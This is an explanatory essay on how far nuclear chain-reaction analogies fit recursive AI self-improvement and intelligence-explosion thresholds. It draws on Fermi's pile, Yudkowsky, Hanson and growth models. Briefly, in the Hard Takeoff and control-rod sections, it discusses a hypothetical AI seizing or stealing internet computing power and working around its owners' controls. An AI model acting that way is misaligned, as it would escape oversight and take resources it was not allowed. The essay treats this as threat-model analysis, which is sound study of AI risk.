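# Chain-reaction analogies for recursive self-improvement: critical thresholds, research share and runaway leads

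## What is a nuclear chain reaction, and what is recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the research that produces better AI. If each improvement makes enough further improvement possible, progress can sustain itself. If each one helps only a little, the effect dies away, and the pace of progress still depends on human researchers' work. A heap of uranium behaves similarly. A stray neutron either releases a few more before the reaction dies out, or starts a chain reaction that grows until something stops it, and a very small change in the heap determines which happens. Alan Turing compared minds to such a heap, and Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) applied the comparison to AI that improves AI.

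### Fission and the multiplication factor

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it can split into two lighter nuclei, a process called fission. Each fission releases energy and, on average, between two and three neutrons. Those neutrons can split other nuclei, which release more neutrons that can cause further fissions. This repeating process is called a chain reaction.

The chain may not continue, because some neutrons escape through the surface of the uranium and nuclei absorb others without splitting. The multiplication factor, k, accounts for these losses. It is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before (University of Idaho, *Neutron multiplication factor*). A pile of uranium is subcritical when k is below 1, critical when k equals 1 and supercritical when k is above 1. A nuclear power station running at a steady level is critical.

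Small differences in k matter because they compound. If a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons, then after 1,000 generations it will have fewer than one left on average if k is 0.99, but about 21 million if k is 1.01. A generation may last less than a thousandth of a second, so this divergence can happen in under a second.

A subcritical pile is not inert, though. Add one neutron to it. That neutron leads on average to k neutrons, those lead to k², the next generation has k³, and so on, so the total number that ever exist is

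S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Multiplying S by k gives the same series without its first term, so kS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1 − k). The total is finite for any k below 1, but it can be large when k is close to 1.

| k | Total neutrons from one, 1/(1 − k) | Generations until half the current neutrons are gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 69 |

Raising k by a tenth, from 0.9 to 0.99, multiplies the total by ten. The same formula covers a steady source of neutrons. In a worked example from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Effect of Reactivity Changes on Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), a source that emits 1,000 neutrons a second sustains a level of 2,500 a second when k is 0.6 and 71,400 a second when k is 0.986. Both piles are subcritical, so their neutron levels would die away if someone removed the source. Someone who saw only the output would see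 it climb steeply well before k reached the threshold, and might easily mistake amplification for a self-sustaining chain reaction.

When k is 1 or more, the series has no finite sum, and one neutron is enough, on average, to sustain the population or make it grow without a source.

### Chicago Pile-1

In 1942, a team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi built the first pile to cross the threshold, in a rackets court beneath the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. The pile consisted of graphite bricks, many of them holding lumps of uranium metal or uranium oxide. Graphite slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so k rose with every layer the team added.

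Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, recorded the approach to the threshold. Each night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and the next morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The only source of neutrons was spontaneous fission in the uranium. The foil registered 42 counts a minute at layer 15, 470 at layer 36, 4,400 at layer 51 and 12,400 at layer 54. The source grew slowly as the pile grew, but subcritical multiplication, the factor 1/(1 − k), rose sharply as k approached 1.

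A curve that rises towards infinity is hard to extrapolate, so Fermi used the square of the pile's effective radius divided by the count, which falls to zero at the point where the count would become infinite. This number was 390 at layer 15 and 9.5 at layer 54, and the line through the points reached zero at about layer 56. The team laid a 57th layer and stopped. Well before the pile reached layer 56, they had begun keeping strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons strongly, in slots in the pile as a precaution. Any one strip was enough to hold k below 1. They took the strips out once a day to check how close the pile was to the threshold.

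According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), a history based on participants' accounts, the physicist George Weil drew out the last control rod in steps on 2 December while Fermi watched the instruments. After each step the counters sped up and the pen on the chart recorder rose, then levelled off where Fermi had predicted, because with k still below 1 each rod position had a finite level that he could calculate. At 3:25 in the afternoon (3:36 by the time that later became official), Fermi asked for the rod to be drawn out another foot and told his colleague Arthur Compton, "It will not level off." The trace kept climbing. After watching for 28 minutes, the group dropped a safety rod into the pile, which had reached a power of about half a watt.

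With all the cadmium removed, k was about 1.0006. Later accounts of how fast the neutrons multiplied at that value differ from Fermi's. Yudkowsky writes that the intensity doubled every two minutes, and *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, uses that rate to calculate a 16,000-fold rise over 28 minutes. Fermi reported a doubling roughly every minute. He also gave a "relaxation time" of about two minutes, which to a physicist means the time to grow by a factor of about 2.7, and so corresponds to a doubling in about 83 seconds. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the bomb project, mistakenly explained relaxation time as the doubling time, which is a likely source of the two-minute figure. The length of the run is also uncertain, since Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) reports that the pile was critical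 for only 4.5 minutes. The 16,000-fold figure is therefore unreliable, but a doubling time of one to two minutes is safe and precise enough for the comparison with AI.

### Prompt and delayed neutrons

A minute is a surprisingly long time in a neutron chain reaction. With k at 1.0006, each generation is 0.06% larger than the last, so doubling takes about 1,155 generations (the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 0.0006). The doubling time therefore depends on how long a generation lasts.

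Generation time is how long one trip round the loop takes. In a chain reaction, it runs from the release of a neutron to the release of new neutrons by the fission it causes. Most neutrons are prompt, meaning that they are released at the moment of fission. A prompt neutron slows down and moves about until a uranium nucleus absorbs it and splits almost at once. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons* (1993), part of a handbook for reactor staff, puts the generation time for prompt neutrons at between a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a second in a reactor that runs on slow neutrons. At a ten-thousandth of a second each, 1,155 generations take 0.12 seconds. If all the neutrons in Fermi's pile had been prompt, the same k of 1.0006 would therefore have doubled the intensity about every tenth of a second, which is also Yudkowsky's figure.

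That estimate is approximate, because the handbook's figure is for reactors that use water to slow the neutrons, and a generation in graphite may well last longer. If it lasted a thousandth of a second, the doubling time would be a little over one second. Either rate is too fast for someone to push a rod back in by hand, since at one doubling per second the intensity rises a thousandfold in ten seconds.

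A small minority of neutrons slowed the real pile. Some fission fragments are unstable and release a neutron when they decay. For uranium-235, these delayed neutrons make up 0.65% of the total. Physicists sort the fragments that emit them into six groups, with half-lives from about a quarter of a second to almost a minute. The average delay is 12.5 seconds, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993). Averaged over all neutrons, prompt and delayed, the generation time is therefore 0.0065 × 12.5, or about 0.08 seconds, which is some 800 times longer than with prompt neutrons alone. At 1,155 generations per doubling, the doubling time is roughly 94 seconds, close to what Fermi measured.

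Averages can mislead here, because a fast process and a slow one running side by side do not simply blend. If the prompt neutrons could sustain a chain by themselves, the reaction would run away and the delayed ones would make no difference. In Fermi's pile they could not, because without the delayed 0.65%, k falls from 1.0006 to about 0.994 (Yudkowsky rounds the delayed share to 0.6% and gets 0.9946). With k below 1, the pile was subcritical on prompt neutrons alone, so one neutron gives rise to a family of about 1/(1 − 0.994), or some 170, which dies out in well under a second. The family leaves behind fragments that later release about 1.1 delayed neutrons on average, and each of those starts a new family. The chain continued only because that number was above 1, and it could go no faster than the fragments decayed.

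This made the pile easy to control. Fermi found that the relaxation time was about four hours when a control rod was one centimetre from its critical position, and that an operator could hold the power steady by occasionally moving the rod a centimetre or two, mostly to make up for changes in air pressure.

Fermi's pile was still only about 0.6% short of prompt critical, the point at which prompt neutrons can sustain the chain alone (k of about 1.0065). According to *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, a declassified paper from the early years of reactors, the reaction doubles in minutes or seconds when it depends on delayed neutrons, and in a small fraction of a second when prompt neutrons suffice. Yudkowsky notes that k may be around 2.3 in a bomb, so the neutrons more than double in every generation.

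A pile therefore has two thresholds. Growth begins at the first and becomes too fast to control at the second. The slow growth between them gives no sign of how close the second is, so Fermi could not have located it from the chart recorder's trace. He knew where it was because he knew about delayed neutrons.

### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, made the classic argument in 1965 that machine intelligence could behave in a similar way. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably"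 follow, and concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

The early steps of Good's argument are hard to fault. If the best machine that humans can design is a better designer than they are, it can presumably design a machine better than itself. The weak point is the word "explosion". Suppose the first machine's successor is better by some amount, the next step adds half that amount, and the next a quarter. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the total improvement never exceeds twice the first step, just as in a subcritical pile with k at 0.5. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on what else the argument needs, a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Whether anything like that holds is an empirical question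 that Good's definitions cannot settle. Good also doesn't say how long each step would take. A chain of ever better machines built twenty years apart would be very different from one built a week apart.

Current usage distinguishes recursive self-improvement from an intelligence explosion, while Good's paragraph treats them together. Recursive self-improvement is any contribution by AI to the research that produces better AI, whether or not humans still take part. An engineer who has a language model write part of the code for training its successor is engaged in it, and a company whose AI systems chose, ran and judged every experiment would be engaged in it much more fully. An intelligence explosion is rapidly accelerating growth in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement can go on for years without an intelligence explosion, just as a subcritical pile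 can multiply neutrons indefinitely as long as it has a neutron source.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a general economic speedup. The economist Robin Hanson has modelled an economy in which computers running copies of human minds do skilled work and output doubles within months. But the model includes no minds more capable than human ones, so it doesn't cover what such minds might design.

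### What goes into AI research

A nuclear pile has one kind of neutron. AI research has several inputs, which grow at different speeds and by different means.

Algorithms are the methods developers use to train and run AI systems. A better algorithm gets the same capability from less computing, or more capability from the same amount. Because an algorithm is information, a developer can copy a better one to every machine just by installing new software.

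Computing hardware means chips, and the data centres and electricity that keep them running. Research uses it for experiments and training runs, and to run any AI systems that do research work. Adding more takes years because it requires expanding factories, construction and power supply.

Human labour is the work of people who think of experiments, write code and interpret the results. It grows as fast as laboratories can hire researchers and universities can train them.

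Once AI systems can do part of that human work, the inputs are no longer separate. The amount of research labour an AI system supplies depends on how many copies the hardware can run and how capable each copy is, and better algorithms raise both. If a new method halves the computing power a model needs, its owner can run twice as many copies on the same chips the next day, and those copies may find further methods. This is the shortest loop in AI research, and it involves only software. An intelligence explosion driven by this loop, with hardware and human staff held fixed, is called a software intelligence explosion. In a second loop, AI helps design better chips, factories make them, and more or better AI runs on them. This loop may be just as strong, but each cycle requires building physical things. Yudkowsky draws the line between prompt and delayed roughly between these two loops, and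 reserves the term "prompt critical" for an AI that can reinvest its gains without waiting for new chip factories.

Human researchers are most like the external source of neutrons in a subcritical pile. As long as AI cannot sustain progress without them, the system multiplies their ideas, possibly by a large factor. A pile with k at 0.9 yields ten neutrons for every one put in. Similarly, a laboratory whose AI tools increased its output tenfold could still be below the threshold, even though it would be changing the world quickly.

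### Gain per cycle and time per cycle

The growth of any loop of this kind, in uranium or in research, depends on its gain, which is how much one cycle returns for what went in, and on how long the cycle takes. In the pile, these are k and the generation time, T. After a time t, the starting quantity has multiplied by k raised to the power t/T, and for k slightly above 1 the doubling time is about 0.69 × T/(k − 1). The threshold for growth depends only on the gain. Shortening the cycle makes a subcritical loop die out sooner, but in a supercritical loop it can cut the doubling time from a minute to a tenth of a second.

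Both quantities, the gain per cycle and the length of a cycle, are harder to define for AI. Software improvements, unlike neutrons, are not interchangeable, so someone has to choose a unit before the gain per cycle means anything. The relevant threshold is also stricter. A critical pile only sustains its reaction, and human research already sustained itself before AI contributed to it, so for AI research "above the threshold" means that progress speeds itself up. A cycle could be the few hours an AI system takes to test a code change, the months of a large training run or the years it takes to build a chip factory.

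Any cycle can be used, as long as the gain and the time both belong to it. Fermi's pile grew by a factor of 1.0006 every 0.08 seconds. It is equally correct to say that it grew by a factor of about 1.1 every 12.5 seconds, counting from one set of delayed neutrons to the next. Both descriptions imply a doubling in about a minute and a half. Combining the gain from the second with the time from the first would wrongly imply that the pile doubled in just over half a second.

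## Who compared thinking to a nuclear pile, and how far does the comparison hold?

Turing (1950) compared thinking to a nuclear pile in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, fifteen years before Good described an intelligence explosion. He was answering an objection he took from Ada Lovelace, a nineteenth-century writer on mechanical computing, that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. On that view, Turing wrote, a machine given an idea responds for a while and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. A pile below critical size behaves the same way. The idea corresponds to a neutron entering from outside, and the disturbance it causes dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance would very likely keep growing until it destroyed the pile.

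Turing thought that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that they produce, on average, less than one idea for each idea they receive. He thought a smallish proportion are supercritical, so that one idea can lead to a whole theory of secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas. Animals' minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" In practice, he proposed building a simple machine and teaching it as one teaches a child. He called the comparison one of two "recitations tending to produce belief", not a convincing argument.

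This version fits the physics closely. The mind stands for the pile, its quality sets k, and ideas pass through it like neutrons without changing it. Because the mind doesn't change, the analogy doesn't cover self-improvement. A supercritical mind in Turing's sense could produce theories all its life without getting any better at producing them. An analogy for AI that improves AI would need neutrons that alter the pile.

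The mathematician John von Neumann came closer in work published in 1966, after his death. He proposed that machines that build other machines have a critical size. Machines above that size could build others more complex and capable than themselves, and the process could become "explosive".

### Yudkowsky's versions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applied the threshold to an AI that improves itself. In a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that an AI's abilities could jump once it passed "some threshold of criticality". He noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, when splitting a handful of nuclei took hours or weeks of work.

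Yudkowsky developed the idea in late 2008, in a blog debate with Hanson that was later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). His post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* separates two ways in which one development can lead to another. In a cascade, each step differs from the last, as when farming led to trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. In a cycle, the same process repeats, with its output becoming its next input. Yudkowsky used Chicago Pile-1 to show that a cycle can change its behavior abruptly even though each step works the same way. The physics of a neutron hitting a nucleus was the same at layer 57 as at layer 56, but adding layer 57 greatly changed how the pile behaved. A chain reaction dies out when k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission, is 0.9994, and keeps growing when k is 1.0006.

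The example correctly describes where the process ends up, but it is less useful as a guide to what an observer would see at the threshold. At the rates in Fermi's pile, a chain reaction just above the threshold takes a minute or two to double, and one just below it takes about as long to halve, so charts of the two would look almost the same for the first few seconds.

A week later, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky explained why he expected AI to have a feedback cycle that was missing from earlier history. Evolution made brains more capable, but this did not improve the process of evolution itself. People then developed science and technology while their brain circuitry stayed roughly constant. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms would be improving its own ability to make improvements. He compared this to an investor who stops spending the interest on a bond and uses it to buy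 more bonds, so that a steady income begins to compound.

A program that can improve itself may soon stop improving. Yudkowsky's example was an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. If its owner runs it on its own code, it gets one boost in speed, perhaps 50%, and then stops improving. Even a compiler that used the time it saved to search for more savings might not get far. If the first pass makes it 20% faster and each later gain is a fifth of the one before, as in a subcritical pile with k at 0.2, its speed rises to 24% above the original, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%. Another example was EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that could revise its own rules of thumb, including the rules for revising rules. It made a few useful changes to itself and then stalled.

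Yudkowsky concluded from this that a self-improving AI should "either flatline or blow up". He argued that a soft takeoff, a rise slow enough for people to follow, would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he called an extremely narrow "keyhole". Hanson replied that whether the loop is new depends on which of its features one emphasises, since earlier kinds of growth had also opened new channels for growth. For him, the important question was how closely those cases resembled an AI changing its own design.

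Readers attacked the keyhole argument in the comments on the next post, *Hard Takeoff*. One pointed out that the equation for compound growth works with any growth rate, and that no special value divides slow from fast. Another asked how Yudkowsky could call one outcome unlikely when he had said in the same post that nobody could predict the trajectory. He replied that it is hard to predict exactly where an asteroid will go, but much easier to estimate how small a window it must pass through to hit the Earth.

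Fermi's pile complicates that answer because it passed through the window. It grew at a pace people could follow because k lay in the band between the pile's two thresholds. An unguided process would probably miss such a narrow band, as Yudkowsky argued, but Fermi knew where it was and aimed for it. AI research also differs from an asteroid on a random path, because its loops depend on training runs, chip factories and human decisions, which all take time. As one commenter put it, the work is tied to the human timescale at the start. A slow rise could therefore last as long as those delays do.

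*Hard Takeoff* also contains the version of the comparison that most resembles a real pile. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose planned improvements to itself would take fifty years. It then seizes poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents them, and gets 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the planned changes take five years instead of fifty. Every later improvement to its code also runs on 10,000 times as much hardware, which makes each one more likely to lead to others. Yudkowsky compared the extra hardware to extra uranium, which gives each neutron more nuclei to hit and can take a pile from subcritical to supercritical.

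By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating k as a return on investment, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* used it to describe three possible futures. In one, the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. The argument for this outcome is that most problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an AI that invests an amount of work w gets back only the logarithm of w. If w is 1,000, the return is 6.908, using the natural logarithm. Reinvesting that gain raises the return to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Yudkowsky imagined a world in which people could build an AI as able as von Neumann but would find it not worth the cost, because even millions of copies would do only slightly more science than one.

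In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and on this argument an economy that includes AI will do the same at a gradually rising rate, with no single AI mattering much. Hanson had predicted that such an economy would have a doubling time between a month and a year. In the "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 even without slow steps such as building chip factories. Yudkowsky's case for it rested partly on human evolution, in which later steps towards human intelligence did not take ten times as long as earlier ones. All the compound growth since then has come from people who could not enlarge or rewire their brains, but an AI could expand its own hardware and rewrite its own code.

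In a footnote to the passage on Fermi, Yudkowsky notes that uranium atoms are not intelligent and adds, "No argument by analogy is intended". He wanted to start with a simple process on the way to a more complicated one. This fairly describes how the 2013 paper uses k, as a label for positions that then need their own evidence.

### What the narrow margin teaches

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further than that footnote. It draws a safety lesson from the pile, which is that in nature a useful setting can be very close to a disastrous one. A reactor does nothing useful until k reaches 1, and it runs out of control if k goes about 0.65% higher.

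The Chicago team survived this with few of the precautions a modern inspector would look for. The pile stood in the middle of a city with no containment building, and the people stacking the bricks were school dropouts earning money before their military service. *If Anyone Builds It* credits Fermi's understanding of neutrons for the safe outcome, but concedes that even good understanding has gaps. The Castle Bravo bomb test had three times its expected yield because the designers had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert. The tale ends with a dialogue in an imagined world that has the bricks but no Fermi. One speaker sees no reason to stop adding bricks while scientists disagree about where the danger begins, and the other answers that their disagreement is the reason to stop.

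The number in this lesson does not carry over to AI. It comes from the delayed neutrons of uranium-235, and nothing known about AI research implies a margin of that size, or any margin. A pile that overshoots also does not become an atomic bomb. According to the supplement, it ends in burning graphite or melted uranium, and a bomb needs explosives to force k far higher. The point about ignorance still holds. People who do not know where a threshold is cannot rely on stopping just short of it, or tell when it is near. The dialogue is therefore an argument for caution where a mistake would do great harm, but it gives no forecast.

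### A jump in one pile and a jump in history

Yudkowsky's analogy is about a single pile going from almost inert to extremely reactive as someone adds material. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, warned readers not to confuse this with the leap in explosive power that nuclear weapons brought. In 1940 no one had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 it was five million times as effective. That leap came from moving directly from chemical energy to nuclear energy, which is far more concentrated. Grace saw no obvious counterpart to that in AI.

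She also considered whether the two could be connected. Weak nuclear weapons may never have appeared because nothing happens below the critical mass. But nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until the discovery of fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even a gradual rise in power over those years would have been far faster than the progress of earlier explosives, so the threshold in a pile can explain only a tiny part of the leap.

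Grace is right that the abrupt arrival of nuclear weapons doesn't show that AI will arrive abruptly. An invention can appear suddenly without any feedback. But the pile comparison doesn't depend on the history of weapons. It concerns how a process behaves once its improvements feed back into it, and Grace allowed that there may be an important analogy there. Such a feedback loop can pass its threshold even after decades of gradual work.

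### Neutrons are alike and improvements are not

Yudkowsky himself raised another difficulty in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. Neutrons are interchangeable, so the reaction in a pile grows along an almost perfectly smooth curve at a rate physicists can calculate. But a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Each gain needs a new idea, and some ideas are worth a thousand others. His answer was to consider the average multiplication factor over many improvements, which could still be informative if improvements set off further improvements regularly enough.

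The comparison works for a large research field, where thousands of small gains even out. It works less well for one system near the threshold, because a single large insight or dead end could decide whether the chain continues. Neutron chains also start from chance events, but a pile soon contains so many neutrons that chance stops mattering, whereas a laboratory may make only a few major advances a year.

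### Fuel, neutrons and what k means for AI

A more technical objection is that a pile has two variables, while a simple model of self-improvement has one. In a pile, the amount and arrangement of the fuel set k, and the quantity that grows is the number of neutrons. At low power the neutrons have almost no effect on the fuel, so their number doesn't affect whether the pile is supercritical. The simplest models of self-improvement contain only capability, which produces more capability. They have nothing that corresponds to the fuel, so it is unclear what k would be.

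Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models whether the effect of a small extra improvement, beyond the progress that would have happened anyway, grows or shrinks from one development cycle to the next. The extra improvement corresponds to the neutrons, and the whole research process, including people, corresponds to the pile. Burtsev's version of k is the gain in later research productivity from the extra capability, after losses such as ideas that fail in testing, divided by how much harder the next step becomes. If one more unit of capability raises productivity by 6% through feedback and lowers it by 5% because easy ideas are running out, the ratio is 1.2 and the improvement is amplified.

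So k has a meaning for AI, but its value changes as the AI improves. A pile with k at 0.75 stays at 0.75 until someone adds uranium, because the chain reaction does not enlarge the pile. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, k starts at 0.75 and rises past 1 because better AI makes the research process pass on more of its gains. It peaks at about 1.06, then falls below 1 again as good ideas become scarce, well before the system reaches what the model labels artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks. Although k exceeds 1 only briefly and slightly, the system reaches AGI in about 13 years, compared with 24 with no feedback.

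These dates are illustrative, because Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to show different kinds of behaviour. The shapes of the curves matter more, and they weaken several popular readings of the comparison. Crossing the threshold may produce no visible change, because the rate at which improvements amplify rises smoothly from zero. Fast progress doesn't prove that the loop is supercritical, because money, computing and human effort can also produce it. In the mildest scenario, feedback never reaches the threshold but still brings AGI forward by 2.7 years and superintelligence, a much higher level, by about 22 years. A supercritical period can also end on its own.

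In a speech, Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, gave the popular reading in its simplest form. Tang described criticality as the moment when a model no longer needs humans to train a stronger successor, which then builds a stronger one still. Once this process starts, Tang said, it "does not stop". This matches a pile that can run without an outside source of neutrons. But whether AI development needs humans is a separate question from whether it accelerates. In Burtsev's model, a laboratory full of people can be above the threshold if it uses AI's contributions efficiently, and a fully automated one can be below it if most of its output fails in testing.

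### Fermi could calculate k

Fermi knew roughly what layer 57 of the pile would do before he built it. Nobody has comparable knowledge of AI. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that researchers lack a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI by adding resources or changing its algorithms, so they should not expect predictions as exact as Fermi's. He hoped only to answer coarser questions, such as whether self-improvement could pass the threshold at all.

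In 2008 a reader turned Yudkowsky's Fermi story against him, arguing that Hanson was closer to Fermi because he had an established theory and a definite prediction. Yudkowsky, in this reader's view, was more like a bystander telling Fermi that some unforeseen event might upset the calculation. Another reader replied that Fermi had a precise mechanism, which he had tested by experiment, while Hanson was extrapolating from a few very different episodes in economic history. That reader added that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model either. The exchange fairly represents the argument at the time, when both sides appealed to physics but neither had a model as precise or well tested.

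Another nuclear story that writers on AI tell shows the same contrast. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists considered whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which discusses AI systems that carry out AI research without human help, recounts that Compton set the highest acceptable chance of disaster at three in a million. The test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. Such a limit is useful only if people can work out whether the risk is above or below it.

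Measurement could still close part of the gap between Fermi and AI researchers. Fermi used layer-by-layer counts as well as theory to find the threshold. Burtsev proposes a similar method for AI, measuring whether each increase in research capability is becoming more effective at producing the next. Researchers might detect such a change before progress visibly takes off. However, Fermi's method worked because every layer was made of much the same material and obeyed the same known law, whereas a new way of training AI could change the trend between one measurement and the next. Researchers would also learn nothing from these measurements about a second threshold like prompt criticality.

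### Uranium does not work around its control rods

Yudkowsky argued that growth through self-improvement belongs to economics more than to physics, because an agent that runs into an obstacle looks for an easier route. A capable AI with goals of its own might take one its owners had not allowed, such as stealing computing power. By contrast, if an operator pushes a cadmium rod into a pile, the bricks will not push it out or rearrange themselves so that it absorbs fewer neutrons.

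This makes the pile too reassuring as a guide to control, since the reactor's safety depended on rods that stayed where people put them. The same point already applies to research run entirely by humans. A laboratory that cannot buy enough chips will work harder on methods that need fewer, so a bottleneck that looks decisive today may last only a year or two. Working around an obstacle still takes time, though, and some obstacles cannot be avoided. *Hard Takeoff* itself grants that physics limits what finite hardware can do and how fast anyone can assemble more of it. Governments and rival companies can also respond to an AI's behaviour, which nothing in a pile can do.

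### Fire, epidemics and other feedback loops

Other processes have thresholds too, and some of them avoid the pile's faults. They differ mainly in what growth does to the multiplication factor.

| Process | What multiplies | Effect of growth on the multiplication factor | How people learn its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pile | Neutrons | Almost none at low power; in a well-designed reactor, heat lowers it | Calculation, and measurement below the threshold |
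| Fire | Heat | Raises it as nearby fuel warms, until fuel or air runs short | Tests on the same fuel |
| Epidemic | Infections | Lowers it as people become immune | Estimates from case counts |
| AI research | Improvements | Could raise it or lower it | No direct measurement yet |

A fire can be described with one variable, heat. Burning fuel gives off heat, which ignites the fuel beside it, and the fire goes out if heat escapes faster than the fire produces it. The same quantity therefore both grows and has to pass a threshold, as in the simple models of self-improvement. A damp log needs more than a spark to catch, whereas a pile just above critical can start from a few stray neutrons. Yudkowsky's account of how an AI would begin sounds more like lighting a fire than stacking uranium. In it, a newly built AI left to improve itself would stall almost at once, so its programmers push it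 along until its improvements are large enough to lead to others. But fire has no equivalent of delayed neutrons, so only the pile shows how a fast loop can sit just below its own threshold while a slow one determines how quickly the reaction grows.

An epidemic is a better comparison than a nuclear pile for a process that uses up its own opportunities. Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects, and Burtsev borrows the term for his ratio. Suppose the number is 2 when a disease arrives. Once half the population is immune, half of the contacts that would have passed the disease on no longer do, so the number falls to 1 and the outbreak stops growing, with half the population still uninfected. Research can slow in the same way as people find the easier ideas. A new variant that escapes existing immunity can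 restart the growth, and in Burtsev's model a major scientific advance has much the same effect, because it opens up new ideas and immediately raises the ratio. An epidemic also resembles AI research in what people can know about it. Epidemiologists estimate the reproduction number from cases, with a delay, rather than from the structure of the virus, and it changes as people alter their behaviour.

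Nuclear piles and epidemics both have countable events, each of which produces a whole number of new ones. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes the term "generation time" from the study of piles, epidemics and populations, and notes that some AI loops will have no distinct generations. An AI that keeps adjusting its own software has no clear moment when it produces a successor, though each trip round the loop still takes time. Ord's illustration is a microphone that picks up the loudspeaker it feeds. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume climbs in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the gap before it can return louder. Listeners often miss steps that short, but a single step in AI research can last months or years.

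## When does a self-improvement loop sustain its own acceleration?

Better AI adds to the labour available for research, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make. The economist Charles Jones (1995) proposed a law of growth in which research labour speeds progress and this rising difficulty slows it. Economists use it to explain why growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers rose exponentially. With one extra assumption, the same law gives a threshold for AI.

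### From human research to AI research

Applied to AI, Jones's law describes software efficiency, A, which is how much useful work AI systems do with a given amount of computing. If L is the amount of research labour, then

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ sets the overall productivity of research. The stepping-on-toes parameter, λ, is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. The fishing-out parameter, β, measures how quickly progress gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

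growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.8. Each time A doubles, the growth rate a fixed staff can achieve falls by 43%, because 2^0.8 is about 1.74. A laboratory would need 74% more researchers to keep its software improving at the same percentage rate.

Now suppose AI does all the research. The amount of labour then depends on how much computing there is, C, and on how much research each unit of computing yields, which is A. So L = C × A, and the growth rate becomes

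growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If C stays fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. A 1% improvement in software adds 1% to the labour force, which raises the growth rate by λ%. It also makes the next improvement harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β%. Growth therefore speeds up only if λ is larger than β, so the research returns, r = λ/β, must exceed a threshold of 1. More computing or more productive research makes growth faster at every level of A, but neither changes whether r exceeds 1.

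*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, illustrates the threshold with imaginary AI researchers that only write papers. At first, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough for the same hardware to run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If those two doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. At the threshold, each doubling needs twice as many papers as the last but takes the same time, because the number of researchers has doubled too.

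Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call growth above this threshold "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that the percentage growth rate rises with the level of technology even when outside inputs such as human labour and computing stay the same. They avoid defining the threshold as recursive self-improvement because people use that term in such different ways. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems and employs two of the paper's authors, notes that some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others require the feedback to produce super-exponential growth or to work without people.

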